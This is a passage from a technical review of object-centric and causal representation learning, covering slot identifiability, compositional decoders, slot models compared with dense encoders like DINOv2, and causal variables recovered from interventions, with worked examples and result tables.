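Slot Attention's masks do not make its decoder exactly compositional, because a softmax gives every slot a little influence on every pixel. To measure how far a decoder is from the condition, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast:

C(f, z) = Σₙ Σ_{j<k} ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖.

For each pixel n and each pair of slots j and k, the contrast multiplies the strength of the pixel's response to slot j by the strength of its response to slot k. The contrast is zero everywhere exactly when the decoder is compositional.

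Suppose an image contains two balls, and one pixel changes at a rate of 0.6 as ball 1 moves right and 0.8 as it moves up. The pixel's gradient for ball 1 is then (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If ball 2 has no effect on the pixel, the pixel contributes 1 × 0 = 0. If the pixel's gradient for ball 2 is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the pixel contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor lowers the formula's value without changing the slots' relative influence. If every gradient is ten times smaller, the contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.005, but ball 2 still has half as much influence on the pixel as ball 1. When scoring image models, the researchers therefore divided each pixel's gradients by their average over the slots and gave less weight to pixels that hardly respond to any slot.

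They measure success with the slot identifiability score. They fit a nonlinear regression that predicts each true slot from each learned one, and match the slots to get the best predictions. Each learned slot's score is its R² for the matched object minus its highest R² for any other object, and the final score is the average over slots. A slot that predicts its own ball with an R² of 0.95 and the other ball with 0.30 scores 0.65. For categorical properties such as shape, they use prediction accuracy instead of R².

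### Tests on synthetic data and sprites

The first experiment used data built to meet the conditions. Brady and colleagues drew three random latent variables for each slot and passed each slot's variables through the same random network, which produced 20 outputs per slot. They trained 180 models, with 2, 3 or 5 slots, six different weights on the compositional contrast, and ten random starting points for each combination. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast had high identifiability scores. Models that reconstructed the data but kept a high contrast scored lower.

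The pattern was similar when the true slots were statistically dependent, but the researchers had to drop the subtraction from the score, because dependent objects can be predicted from each other even in a perfectly separated representation. These data were simpler than images in that each output always belonged to the same slot, whereas a pixel can belong to different objects at different times.

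For the second experiment, they trained three existing kinds of model on 90,000 images of two to four coloured shapes, called sprites, and kept another 10,000 images for evaluation. The first was Slot Attention, and the second was MONet, which picks out and encodes one region of the image after another. They call the third an additive autoencoder, but it multiplies each slot's picture by a normalised mask before adding the pictures, so the theorem for additive decoders does not strictly apply to it. They trained all three without a penalty on the contrast because computing its gradient is too slow for large models.

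Even so, the contrast fell during training in all three. Models with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error tended to have higher identifiability scores. This fits the theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment. The researchers did not vary the contrast directly, so some other feature of a successful run could have both lowered the contrast and separated the objects.

### Information leaking between slots

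The sprite models violated one assumption of the theorem by design. Each model had four slots of 16 numbers, 64 in total, but a scene with four sprites has only 20 true latent variables, five for each sprite: size, colour, shape and two coordinates. Designers of slot models commonly include extra dimensions, partly because they rarely know how many variables an object needs.

The counting proof requires that slots have no spare room. If a slot can hold 16 numbers and its object needs five, the other eleven could describe a different object. Brady and colleagues found signs of this in all three models. The learned slots carried information about a second object, even in models whose slots predicted their own objects well. Lowering the contrast reduced this leakage only slightly.

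Leakage may not show in the reconstructed images. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of two slots holds the positions of both balls, but the decoder draws ball 1 using only the first half of slot 1 and ball 2 using only the first half of slot 2. The reconstruction is exact, the masks match the balls, and the compositional contrast is zero because the decoder doesn't use the extra copies. But each slot predicts both balls' positions with an R² of 1, so the identifiability score is zero.

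The Adjusted Rand Index would be 100% in this case, because it is computed from the masks alone. Clean segmentations show which slot draws an object, but not whether the slot also encodes other objects. A second network trained to predict ball 1's movement from slot 1 could therefore rely on ball 2's position without anyone noticing.

### Allowing objects to interact

Both theories so far rule out most interactions between objects in a photograph. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the more general principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half cannot move without its back half. A concept can be an object, an attribute or an event, though the paper's experiments cover only objects.

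Derivatives measure the complexity of an interaction. The principle holds at order n if latent variables from any two different slots have interactions of at most order n, and if dividing any slot into two parts always leaves an interaction of order n + 1 between those parts.

| Order n | Condition on every pixel f | What one slot may do to another's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (∂f/∂zᵢ)(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 | Nothing |
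| 1 | ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 | Add to them |
| 2 | All third derivatives involving both zᵢ and zⱼ are 0 | Change the other slot's effect at a constant rate |

At n = 0, the condition between slots is compositionality. The condition within a slot is that its parts must affect some of the same pixels, even after any linear recombination of the slot's latent variables. If the condition did not cover recombinations, a slot holding two balls could pass, because its variables could be the balls' average height and the gap between them, each of which moves both balls. Recombining these into the two separate heights shows that the balls do not interact. With recombinations covered, the condition is equivalent to irreducibility.

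At n = 1, slots must combine additively, and within a slot, one part must be able to change the effect of another. Lachapelle and colleagues' assumption of sufficient nonlinearity implies this within-slot condition, but Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that the assumption is stricter than necessary. Brady and colleagues' proof needs a further condition, which keeps the derivatives of different slots from duplicating each other and holds automatically at n = 0.

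The same reasoning explains the separation at each order. If two learned slots each held part of one ball, the decoder could not draw the ball, because the parts interact in a more complex way than the decoder allows between slots.

The order 2 case is new, and it covers generators that are a sum of separate functions of each slot, plus products of two latent variables from different slots. One example is a lamp whose brightness multiplies the whiteness of a fixed wall. A moving ball's shadow generally does not fit, because its effect on a patch of table appears and disappears as the ball passes, while a product changes at a constant rate as either variable changes. The theory allows more kinds of scene than additivity does, but most shadows and occlusions would need a higher order. The team expects its proof to extend to higher orders but has not shown this.

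### A penalty on attention

Calculating these derivatives during training takes too much compute for images, so Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues use an approximation. Their decoder is a Transformer, a network that moves information around using attention weights. To draw pixel l, it gives each slot k a weight Aₗₖ, and the weights for each pixel sum to one. If a pixel puts all its weight on one slot, the other slots cannot affect it through this step. The penalty sums the products AₗⱼAₗₖ over all pixels and all pairs of slots.

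For two slots with weights of 1 and 0, the penalty is 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and an even split gives 0.25. The formula has the same form as the compositional contrast, but the network already computes the attention weights to draw the image, so the penalty adds almost no computation.

A second penalty, taken from the variational autoencoder, raises the loss when a latent variable depends on the image, so variables not needed for reconstruction should end up carrying no information. The encoder is also a Transformer and does not use Slot Attention.

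The team tested the model on Sprites, where objects rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, where objects cast shadows and reflect each other. Two scores are computed from the decoder's derivatives. The grouping score is an Adjusted Rand Index, computed after assigning each pixel to the slot that influences it most. The exclusivity score is that slot's share of the total influence on the pixel, averaged over pixels, and it reaches 100% when no pixel depends on more than one slot. The figures below are percentages averaged over three runs.

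| Encoder / decoder | Penalties | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: exclusivity | CLEVR6: grouping | CLEVR6: exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention / separate decoding with masks | None | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention / Transformer | None | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer / Transformer | None | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer / Transformer | Attention only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
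| Transformer / Transformer | Spare room only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer / Transformer | Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

With both penalties, a general-purpose Transformer separated the sprites at least as well as Slot Attention did. Most of the improvement came from limiting spare room. The attention penalty added another two or three points of exclusivity, and on its own it made the CLEVR6 results worse. The researchers observed that limiting spare room can also reduce the attention penalty even when the model isn't trained to reduce it, which may be why including that penalty added so little.

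The model that decodes slots separately had the highest exclusivity on CLEVR6, 95.3%, but it failed to draw the reflections between objects, which the Transformer with both penalties did draw. When objects interact, a perfect exclusivity score would mean that the model had left something out. Neither score can detect leakage, since both depend only on what the decoder does with the slots.

### Why the encoder can fail on new combinations

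Restricting interactions between slots also helps a decoder draw combinations of objects it has never seen. For the orders of interaction that the theory covers, slots can affect each other only through sums and simple products. The training images determine these terms, just as a short segment of a straight line determines the rest of the line.

Compositionality on the training images is not enough for this, because a decoder might keep its slots apart there and mix them elsewhere. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore require the decoder to be additive everywhere. They also extend the slot identifiability theorem to training data that lack some combinations. This extension requires that each object appears in all its possible states and that the range of latent values is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

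The encoder can fail on new images even when the decoder handles them correctly, because training constrains the encoder only on the training images. Suppose the two balls are at the same height in every training image. An encoder could measure ball 1's height and output it for both balls without making an error in training. Given a new image with ball 1 high and ball 2 low, it would output two high values. An additive decoder would draw the new image correctly from one high value and one low value, but this encoder never produces that pair.

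In their Slot Attention experiments, Wiedemer and colleagues made the decoder additive by computing each slot's mask independently, without a softmax across slots. Given the right latent values, the decoder then rendered new combinations correctly, so the full model's remaining errors came from the encoder. Random starting slots made it harder to train the encoder on shuffled combinations, since encoding the same image twice can give different results. The researchers also warn that naive shuffling could produce implausible scenes, for example by combining two backgrounds.

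In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) show why it is hard to build the restriction into the encoder instead. An additive decoder has zero mixed derivatives between slots, whatever the data set. They prove that the matching encoder has no such simple rule once the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latent variables. Its first and second derivatives at a given image can then take almost any values. For two balls described by four coordinates in total, this threshold is only 64 pixel values.

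Some structure survives, but only for changes that turn one possible image into another. The designer does not know which changes those are for combinations missing from the training data, because the designer has not seen those images. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore learn a decoder and invert it. One method searches for latent values that make the decoder reproduce a new image. Another trains the encoder on images of new combinations generated by the decoder, as Wiedemer's team did. Both require the decoder to generate new combinations correctly. On photorealistic synthetic images, these methods improved results on new combinations without extra data. Encoders trained from scratch without a decoder generally did poorly and needed larger-scale pretraining to improve.

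## Slot models compared with general pretrained vision models

Most of the slot models described so far learned from scratch on simple images. Work on photographs now usually starts from a large pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabeled images. DINOv2 divides an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Researchers call the full set of tokens a dense representation. The design does not reserve any token for an object.

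A designer can still add slots after pretraining. The usual method is DINOSAUR, in which Slot Attention compresses the encoder's tokens into a few slots and a decoder learns to reconstruct the tokens instead of the pixels. If the encoder stays fixed, the slots cannot add to the information about an image in the tokens, but they can lose some of it or make it easier to use.

Researchers judge slots by three measurements that are easy to confuse. Segmentation quality is how well the slots' masks match the known outlines of objects. Downstream accuracy is how well a second model uses the slots to do a task, such as answering questions about the image. Recovery is whether each slot captures the true variables of one object and nothing about the others, which the slot identifiability score measures. Calculating that score requires the true variables, which nobody has for photographs. Rubinstein,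 Prabhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that researchers instead predict properties such as colour from the slots, or decode each slot to see whether the resulting image shows a single object.

### New combinations of familiar properties

The best evidence for slots comes from Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), who measured downstream accuracy in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They tested whether a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres, for example, can answer questions about blue cubes. They rendered their own images to control which combinations appeared in training.

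| Data set | Properties of an object | Possible objects | Share used in training (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | 80% / 40% / 20% |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicle types, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 | 10% / 5% / 1% |
| MOVi-C | 36 everyday items, 3 sizes | 108 | 80% / 40% / 20% |

In each data set, they kept 20% of the possible objects for testing. The three training sets had 40,000 images each, with three to six objects per image, but the harder sets contained fewer kinds of object. For Super-CLEVR, they had to train on much smaller shares of the possible objects, because with the original shares, models handled new combinations as well as familiar ones.

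A transformer then took the question and the image representation as input and selected an answer from a fixed list. DINOv2 represents each image as 256 tokens of 384 numbers, or 98,304 numbers in total. Its slot version uses seven slots of 256 numbers, or 1,792. To separate the effect of slots from that of size, Kapl and colleagues also trained a layer that compresses the dense tokens to seven, and another that expands the slots to the size of the dense representation. They compared accuracy at equal amounts of computation, and repeated the training with 1,024 to 32,768 images.

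The table gives the percentage of correct answers about new combinations. The small question-answering model has two layers and the large one has five. The last two columns are for the large model when given only the question, or when given the true properties of every object instead of an image.

| Training set | Small: dense | Small: slots | Large: dense | Large: slots | Question only | True properties |
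|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 41.4 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 43.9 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

Kapl and colleagues ran the same tests with a second encoder, SigLIP2, which makes 18 comparisons for each question-answering model. With the small model, slots did better than dense tokens in 17. With the large model, slots did better in seven, tied in one and did worse in ten, including all six on the easy sets. On the hard sets, the large model's scores with slots and with dense tokens always differed by less than a point. The finding that slots are better for hard generalisation therefore rests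 mainly on the small model's results.

Slots do have an advantage at equal size. Compressing the dense tokens to seven lowered the large model's score on the easy CLEVRTex set from 85.4% to 78.9%, below the 82.5% for slots. Clustering the tokens into seven groups gave 52.7%. But the comparison is not quite even, because the slots had extra training on images from each data set before any questions were introduced, and the compression layer did not. When Kapl and colleagues gave a similar layer the same extra training, it performed poorly, and they could not tell whether it was unsuitable or needed more tuning.

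Dense tokens also require more computation. With them, the large model needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best slot result on the easy Super-CLEVR set, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slots. Slots compared better when there was less data. On the easy MOVi-C set, the large model did better with dense tokens only when it had all 40,000 images. Extra slots also helped, and eleven of them raised the large model's score on the easy CLEVRTex set to 85.7%, about the same as with dense tokens.

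### Photographs and large language models

Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Lost in the Slots*. They connected dense tokens or slots to pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained the combination to follow instructions about images, and tested it mostly on photographs. The table shows results for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR that also adjusts the encoder, and GLASS is a slot model that uses image-generation features.

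| Representation | Is an object present? (POPE) | Questions about scenes (GQA) | Counting and spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Locating a described object (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense DINOv2 | 86.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 82.6 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 35.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 82.3 | 56.5 | 54.7 | 45.1 |
| GLASS | 82.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 39.7 |

The largest loss is in locating objects, which is surprising for representations designed to separate them. With the smallest language model, DINOSAUR and GLASS beat dense tokens on CV-Bench, and slot models often matched or beat dense tokens on questions about depth and distance. These results, from Dev and colleagues, are exceptions to their own claim that slots do worse in all settings.

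They give three explanations. The first is that dense tokens already group objects well. They trained a simple classifier to tell from two DINOv2 tokens whether their patches belong to the same object. For small objects, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 62% to 75% for grouping patches by slot, depending on the slot model. FT-DINOSAUR did better than the classifier on large objects. But the classifier learned from labelled outlines and the slots did not, so this shows that the tokens contain the information, not that a model can use it without labels.

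The second explanation is that encoding an object into a slot discards information. Dev and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced its contents with the average of the original DINOv2 tokens inside the mask. For FT-DINOSAUR, this raised the score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, from 1,436 to 1,614, compared with 1,661 for dense tokens. A linear predictor's accuracy at identifying the object's category rose from 49% to 61%. But for DINOSAUR, the same replacement raised the MME score only from 1,510 to 1,537 and left category accuracy at 63%. Slot encoding may therefore not be the main cause. FT-DINOSAUR adjusts the encoder, which could explain its larger loss, since the averages came from the original encoder.

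Their third explanation is that slots poorly represent properties such as category and position. But the position test favours dense tokens, because each token had to predict the centre of its own patch, while each slot had to predict the position of a whole object.

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* and interpret it more favourably, stressing that seven slots perform nearly as well as 196 dense tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, their own slot model scored 82.7% on POPE, against 83.3% for DINOv2, and 57.3% against 58.4% on images with unusual textures and backgrounds. On choosing between a correct caption and one with, for example, two attributes swapped, the kind of task where advocates of slots expect them to help most, it scored 83.2% against 88.1%.

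Using more than seven slots did not fully close the gap in two studies. Dev and colleagues ran FT-DINOSAUR with 64 and 144 slots, though it had been trained with only seven, and its POPE score stayed between 83% and 84%. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained DINOSAUR with 35 slots from the start. Its accuracy on GQA rose from 47.5% to 48.1%, compared with 49.3% for dense tokens, but its captions did not improve.

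The results on rendered images and photographs conflict less than they appear to. Dev and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (2024), for training small question-answering models from scratch on the data set used for testing and restricting them to fixed answers. Kapl and colleagues adopted that design, so the criticism applies to their work too. But both teams found that a more capable second model benefits more from dense tokens. In the tests on photographs, DINOSAUR trailed dense tokens on GQA by 4.5 points with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters and by 7.4 points with one of 7 billion. A small model seems to need slots to separate the scene into objects, while a large one seems able to do much of this itself, so its performance is reduced more by the information that slots omit.

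### Objects from a segmentation model

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that slots are no longer needed even for finding objects, because segmentation models do this better. These models learn from images in which the objects are already outlined. One of them, HQES, trained on 151,000 images and was tested on MOVi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 objects each. Although it had never trained on such scenes, it scored 87.2% on the Adjusted Rand Index, while the best slot models scored 71.1%. On a measure of how tightly the masks fit, HQES scored 63.8% and the best slot models scored 29.9%.

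Their method cuts out each object, places it on a grey background, enlarges it, and encodes it separately. If the mask is accurate, no other object's pixels can affect the result, which prevents the kind of leakage found in slots. But the enlarged picture no longer shows the object's original position or size, so a model that needs a ball's position would have to get it from the mask.

They tested the method on photographs of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, such as land behind a seabird. The score is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, scored 83.6% on the full pictures, 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% with HQES's masks.

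To get the two higher figures, the researchers used the correct answer to choose the cut-out, taking the one to which CLIP assigned the highest probability of showing the right kind of bird. They present this as a way to test the masks, not as a usable classifier. When they instead chose the cut-out for which a group of classifiers was most certain, the HQES score fell to 86.8%. On another test with mismatched backgrounds, this rule gave 88.6%, worse than the 91.9% for CLIP without masks.

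Choosing the relevant object thus remains difficult even for a model that separates objects well. Dev and colleagues found a related problem in language models that use dense tokens. When they blacked out everything in the image that the question did not mention, one model's POPE score rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. They suggest using object structure to select the language model's visual input, without compressing that input into slots.

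One argument for slot models is that they were meant to discover objects without the labelled outlines that segmentation models depend on. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to avoid labels when they are available, and point out that infants also learn from motion and depth, not just still pictures. But the difference matters for identifiability, because HQES's division into objects comes from the labels and not from a constraint on the network.

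### The car, the wheel or the bolt

Labelled outlines also specify what counts as one object, which may be unclear from the image alone. A driver needs to locate a whole car, but a mechanic changing a tyre needs to locate the wheel and its bolts. A fixed set of slots commits the model to one division before anyone has chosen the task. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues make the same point about a chair, which could be treated as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. Training a model to reconstruct the image does not determine which division is right.

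Brady and colleagues define an object by whether groups of pixels share information, but this does not remove the difficulty. On a road, the pixels of a car's body and wheels all change with the car's position, so the car counts as one object. In a workshop where the wheels lie apart from the body and move independently, the wheels and body count as separate objects. The division depends on what varies in the images, regardless of what the user wants to do with them.

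One remedy is to give the model two levels of slots. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built two versions. The first finds seven objects and then four parts within each, and the second finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. They compared the models' masks with parts that people had outlined in photographs, counting a part as found if the overlap between the two masks was at least half of their combined area. The first version found 2.2% of the parts and the second 1.7%. The models nearly always linked a part to the right object when they found both, but they found both for less than 1% of the parts. The masks came from a grid of only 16 by 16 patches, which makes small parts hard to outline.

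With the first version's part slots, the model still scored 48.6% on GQA, compared with 48.1% with 35 ordinary slots. A finer division can therefore help a model answer questions even if it doesn't match the parts people name. The researchers suggest that motion, language or task feedback could indicate which division a model should use. They regard current slot models as helpful under constraints, but not as complete vision systems.

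### Where the three measurements disagree

None of these studies measured recovery directly.

| Study | Segmentation quality | Downstream accuracy | Nearest test of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapl and colleagues | – | Questions about new combinations | – |
| Dev and colleagues | Grouping of patches by object | Questions and locating objects | Predicting category and position |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Masks in rendered scenes | Classification with misleading backgrounds | – |
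| Singh and colleagues | Masks in photographs | Questions and choosing captions | – |
| Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | Masks of objects and parts | Captions and questions | – |

Segmentation quality predicts downstream accuracy poorly. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues increased DINOSAUR's slots from seven to 35, its Adjusted Rand Index on photographs fell from 39.9% to 20.3%, while its question-answering accuracy rose slightly. The index falls when a model splits a person into a head and a coat, even if both outlines are perfect. Singh and colleagues likewise found that the best of four slot models at segmentation was the worst at answering general questions about images.

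Better masks can still help. Dev and colleagues filled the masks of both DINOSAUR and FT-DINOSAUR with averaged DINOv2 tokens, so that only the masks differed. FT-DINOSAUR, which has the better masks, scored 1,614 on MME, compared with 1,537 for DINOSAUR. Ordinary comparisons between slot models can hide this benefit because the contents of the slots also differ.

A model can also answer correctly without relying mainly on the slots that cover the relevant objects. Singh and colleagues identified the slots to which each answer was most sensitive and measured how well those slots' masks covered the objects needed for the answer. Their own model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. On the questions it got right, the average overlap was about 58% when they counted its predicted masks regardless of influence, but only about 22% when they counted just the most influential slots. Sensitivity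 is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this drop would be expected if information about an object had leaked into other slots.

Perfect recovery of object properties does not guarantee accurate answers. Kapl and colleagues trained their large question-answering model on the hard CLEVRTex set, giving it the true properties of every object. It correctly answered 99.6% of questions about familiar combinations, but only 76.2% of questions about new ones. No encoder could have supplied better variables, so the remaining errors came from how the question-answering model had learned to use them.

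## Causal variables recovered from interventions

Slots can separate objects, but the variables inside a slot may still be mixed together, and a slot model does not show which variables affect which. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover both the variables and their effects on each other, usually by comparing observations made with and without an intervention.

They describe the system with a structural causal model. This gives each causal variable an equation, called a mechanism, that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Take a dimmer switch, a lamp and the shadow of a vase, with each quantity measured as a deviation from its average:

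- switch setting: s = ε₁
- lamp brightness: l = s + ε₂
- shadow darkness: d = ½l + ε₃

Here ε₁ is the choice of whoever sets the switch, ε₂ comes from fluctuations in the mains voltage, and ε₃ comes from the daylight in the room. The three noise terms are independent. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph s → l → d.

A perfect intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with one that does not depend on the variable's usual causes. Suppose the noise terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the switch is at 1, the lamp at 1.5 and the shadow at 1. Forcing the lamp to −0.5 lowers the shadow to 0 and leaves the switch at 1. Painting the shadow darker would change neither the lamp nor the switch, although someone who merely observes a dark shadow can correctly guess that the lamp is bright.

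### Why a causal graph is not enough

A designer could build these equations into a network as a layer between the encoder and the decoder. The latent variables would then have to obey a causal graph, but they would not have to represent the switch, the lamp and the shadow.

To see why, suppose the noise terms are standard Gaussians, and rotate the first two by 45 degrees, as in the rectangle example:

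ε₁′ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2 and ε₂′ = (ε₂ − ε₁)/√2.

The new noise terms are also independent standard Gaussians. Putting them through the same mechanisms gives

s′ = ε₁′ = l/√2 and l′ = s′ + ε₂′ = √2(l − s).

The variables s′ and l′ have the same joint distribution as s and l and satisfy the same equations. A decoder that first undoes the change produces the same images. But s′, which takes the switch's place, is the lamp's brightness in different units, so the network represents an effect as a cause. The same construction works with any graph, because the rotation comes before the graph's equations. As before, stretching the variables first extends it to non-Gaussian noise.

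*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a combination of two older ones. The first is the impossibility of nonlinear ICA, the special case in which the graph has no arrows. The second is that passive data can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined even when researchers observe the causal variables directly. One early network with a causal layer avoided both problems by using the true causal variables as labels during training.

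### Pairs of images before and after a change

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, replace those labels with pairs of images. For the first image, they draw the noise terms, compute the causal variables and render the result. For the second, they pick at most one variable at random and give it a new random value that doesn't depend on its causes. They keep all the other noise terms the same, recompute the effects and render again. The network receives both images but no label showing which variable they changed.

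Their theorem requires the following:

- The causal graph has no loops, and every statistical independence among the variables follows from the graph.
- The variables are real numbers, and each mechanism is smooth and invertible, so a variable's value and those of its causes determine its noise term.
- The generator is smooth and one-to-one.
- The interventions are perfect and random, and each variable is sometimes the target.

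Under these conditions, any two models that give the same distribution of image pairs have the same causal graph and the same causal variables, up to reordering the variables and re-encoding each one separately. For example, two models of a row of dominoes count as the same under the theorem if one numbers the stones from the front and records which are standing, while the other numbers them from the back and records which have fallen.

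The proof first shows that the intervention targets in any second model that fits the image pairs correspond to the true ones. Each pair involves six values, those of the three variables before and after the intervention. When the intervention is on the lamp, four numbers determine all six values, namely the three noise terms and the new brightness. The pairs therefore lie on a four-dimensional surface in a six-dimensional space, and each target has its own surface. The second model must map each of these surfaces onto one of its own, which pairs its targets with the true ones.

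The next step relies on a perfect intervention making the target's new value independent of everything in the first image. Suppose a learned variable were the lamp's brightness plus the switch setting. After a lamp intervention, it would equal the new brightness plus the old setting, so it would still be correlated with the first image. To be independent of the first image, the learned variable must depend on the lamp's brightness alone. Comparing mechanisms then shows that the arrows match too.

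The rotated model also fails because forcing the lamp to a new value changes both ε₁′ and ε₂′. Under that model, this one intervention would have to be two simultaneous interventions, which the assumptions exclude.

### Learning the variables without searching for the graph

Brehmer and colleagues first built the structural causal model directly into a variational autoencoder, with a graph that the network had to learn. This worked on simple data when training went well. But the variables and the graph are each hard to learn unless the other is right, and training often got stuck on a wrong graph.

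Their second design, the implicit latent causal model, does not represent the graph at all during training. Its latent variables are noise encodings. A noise encoding is the value of the noise term that would have produced the observed value under the normal mechanism. In the lamp example, they are:

| | Switch | Lamp | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value after | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
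| Noise encoding before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Noise encoding after | 1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |

The intervention changed the values of both the lamp and the shadow, but it changed only the lamp's noise encoding. The model can therefore estimate the intervention's target from which noise encoding changed most. It then sets the other noise encodings equal in the two images.

Another part of the network converts noise encodings into causal variables. For each variable, it learns a function whose output, after an intervention on that variable, is independent of the earlier noise. For the lamp, this function has to add the switch's 1 to the lamp's −1.5 to get −0.5, the value set from outside. The function needs the switch's encoding, which implies that the switch affects the lamp. The graph is implicit in these functions, and a separate procedure can extract it after training.

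Brehmer and colleagues tested the model on two kinds of rendered images. The Causal3DIdent images show an object under a coloured spotlight, and the three causal variables are the object's hue, the spotlight's hue and the spotlight's position. They made six versions of this dataset, each with a different causal graph. The CausalCircuit images show a simulated robot arm touching lights that are wired so that some affect others.

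The disentanglement score in the table is 1 when each learned variable helps predict only one true variable. Graph errors are the average number of differences between the arrows in the learned graph and those in the true graph.

| Model | Causal3DIdent: disentanglement | Causal3DIdent: graph errors | CausalCircuit: disentanglement | CausalCircuit: graph errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit latent causal model | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
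| Same pairs, independent latents | 0.82 | 1.67 | 0.34 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 0.66 | – | 0.39 | – |
| Slot Attention | 0.60 | – | 0.38 | – |

The model with independent latents was trained on the same image pairs as the causal model and identified intervention targets just as accurately, in 98% to 100% of cases. Its low disentanglement scores probably come from representing noise terms instead of causal variables. Noise terms are independent, and only one changes in each pair, so they fit that model's assumptions. Such a model could represent l − s where an engineer would want l. Slot Attention failed on CausalCircuit because light spreads across the scene, so no segment of the image corresponds to one lamp.

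On simple synthetic data, the implicit model worked reliably with up to about ten causal variables and got worse beyond that. It also had difficulty when the lights in CausalCircuit could only be on or off, which violates the assumption that the variables are real-valued.

The image pairs are hard to obtain. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) calls them counterfactual, because the second image shows what would have happened under an intervention with everything else unchanged. In the lamp example, the mains voltage and the daylight would have to be the same in both pictures, so a second photograph taken a minute later would not qualify. Brehmer and colleagues themselves describe the setting as "currently far from practical".

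### Actions that switch a mechanism on or off

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) instead uses ordinary sequences, in which an agent acts and the scene changes from one time step to the next. The noise can differ at every step. The network receives the images and the agent's action, such as the position of a robot arm, but no information about which variables the action affects.

The central assumption is that each causal variable has two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when it does not. A hidden binary variable, which depends on the action and the previous state, selects between them. Causal effects must also take at least one time step, so variables at the same time step cannot affect each other.

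Two balls show why the binary restriction helps. Suppose a robot can push either ball upwards, and a push raises the ball's expected height by 1. Each ball's height also has independent Gaussian noise with the same variance. As before, we can rotate the heights z₁ and z₂ to get a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The noise looks the same after the rotation, but the expected values do not:

| Robot pushes | z₁ | z₂ | a | b |
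|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Ball 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both balls | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A single on-off variable can produce the two possible expected values of each true height, but not the three of each rotated variable.

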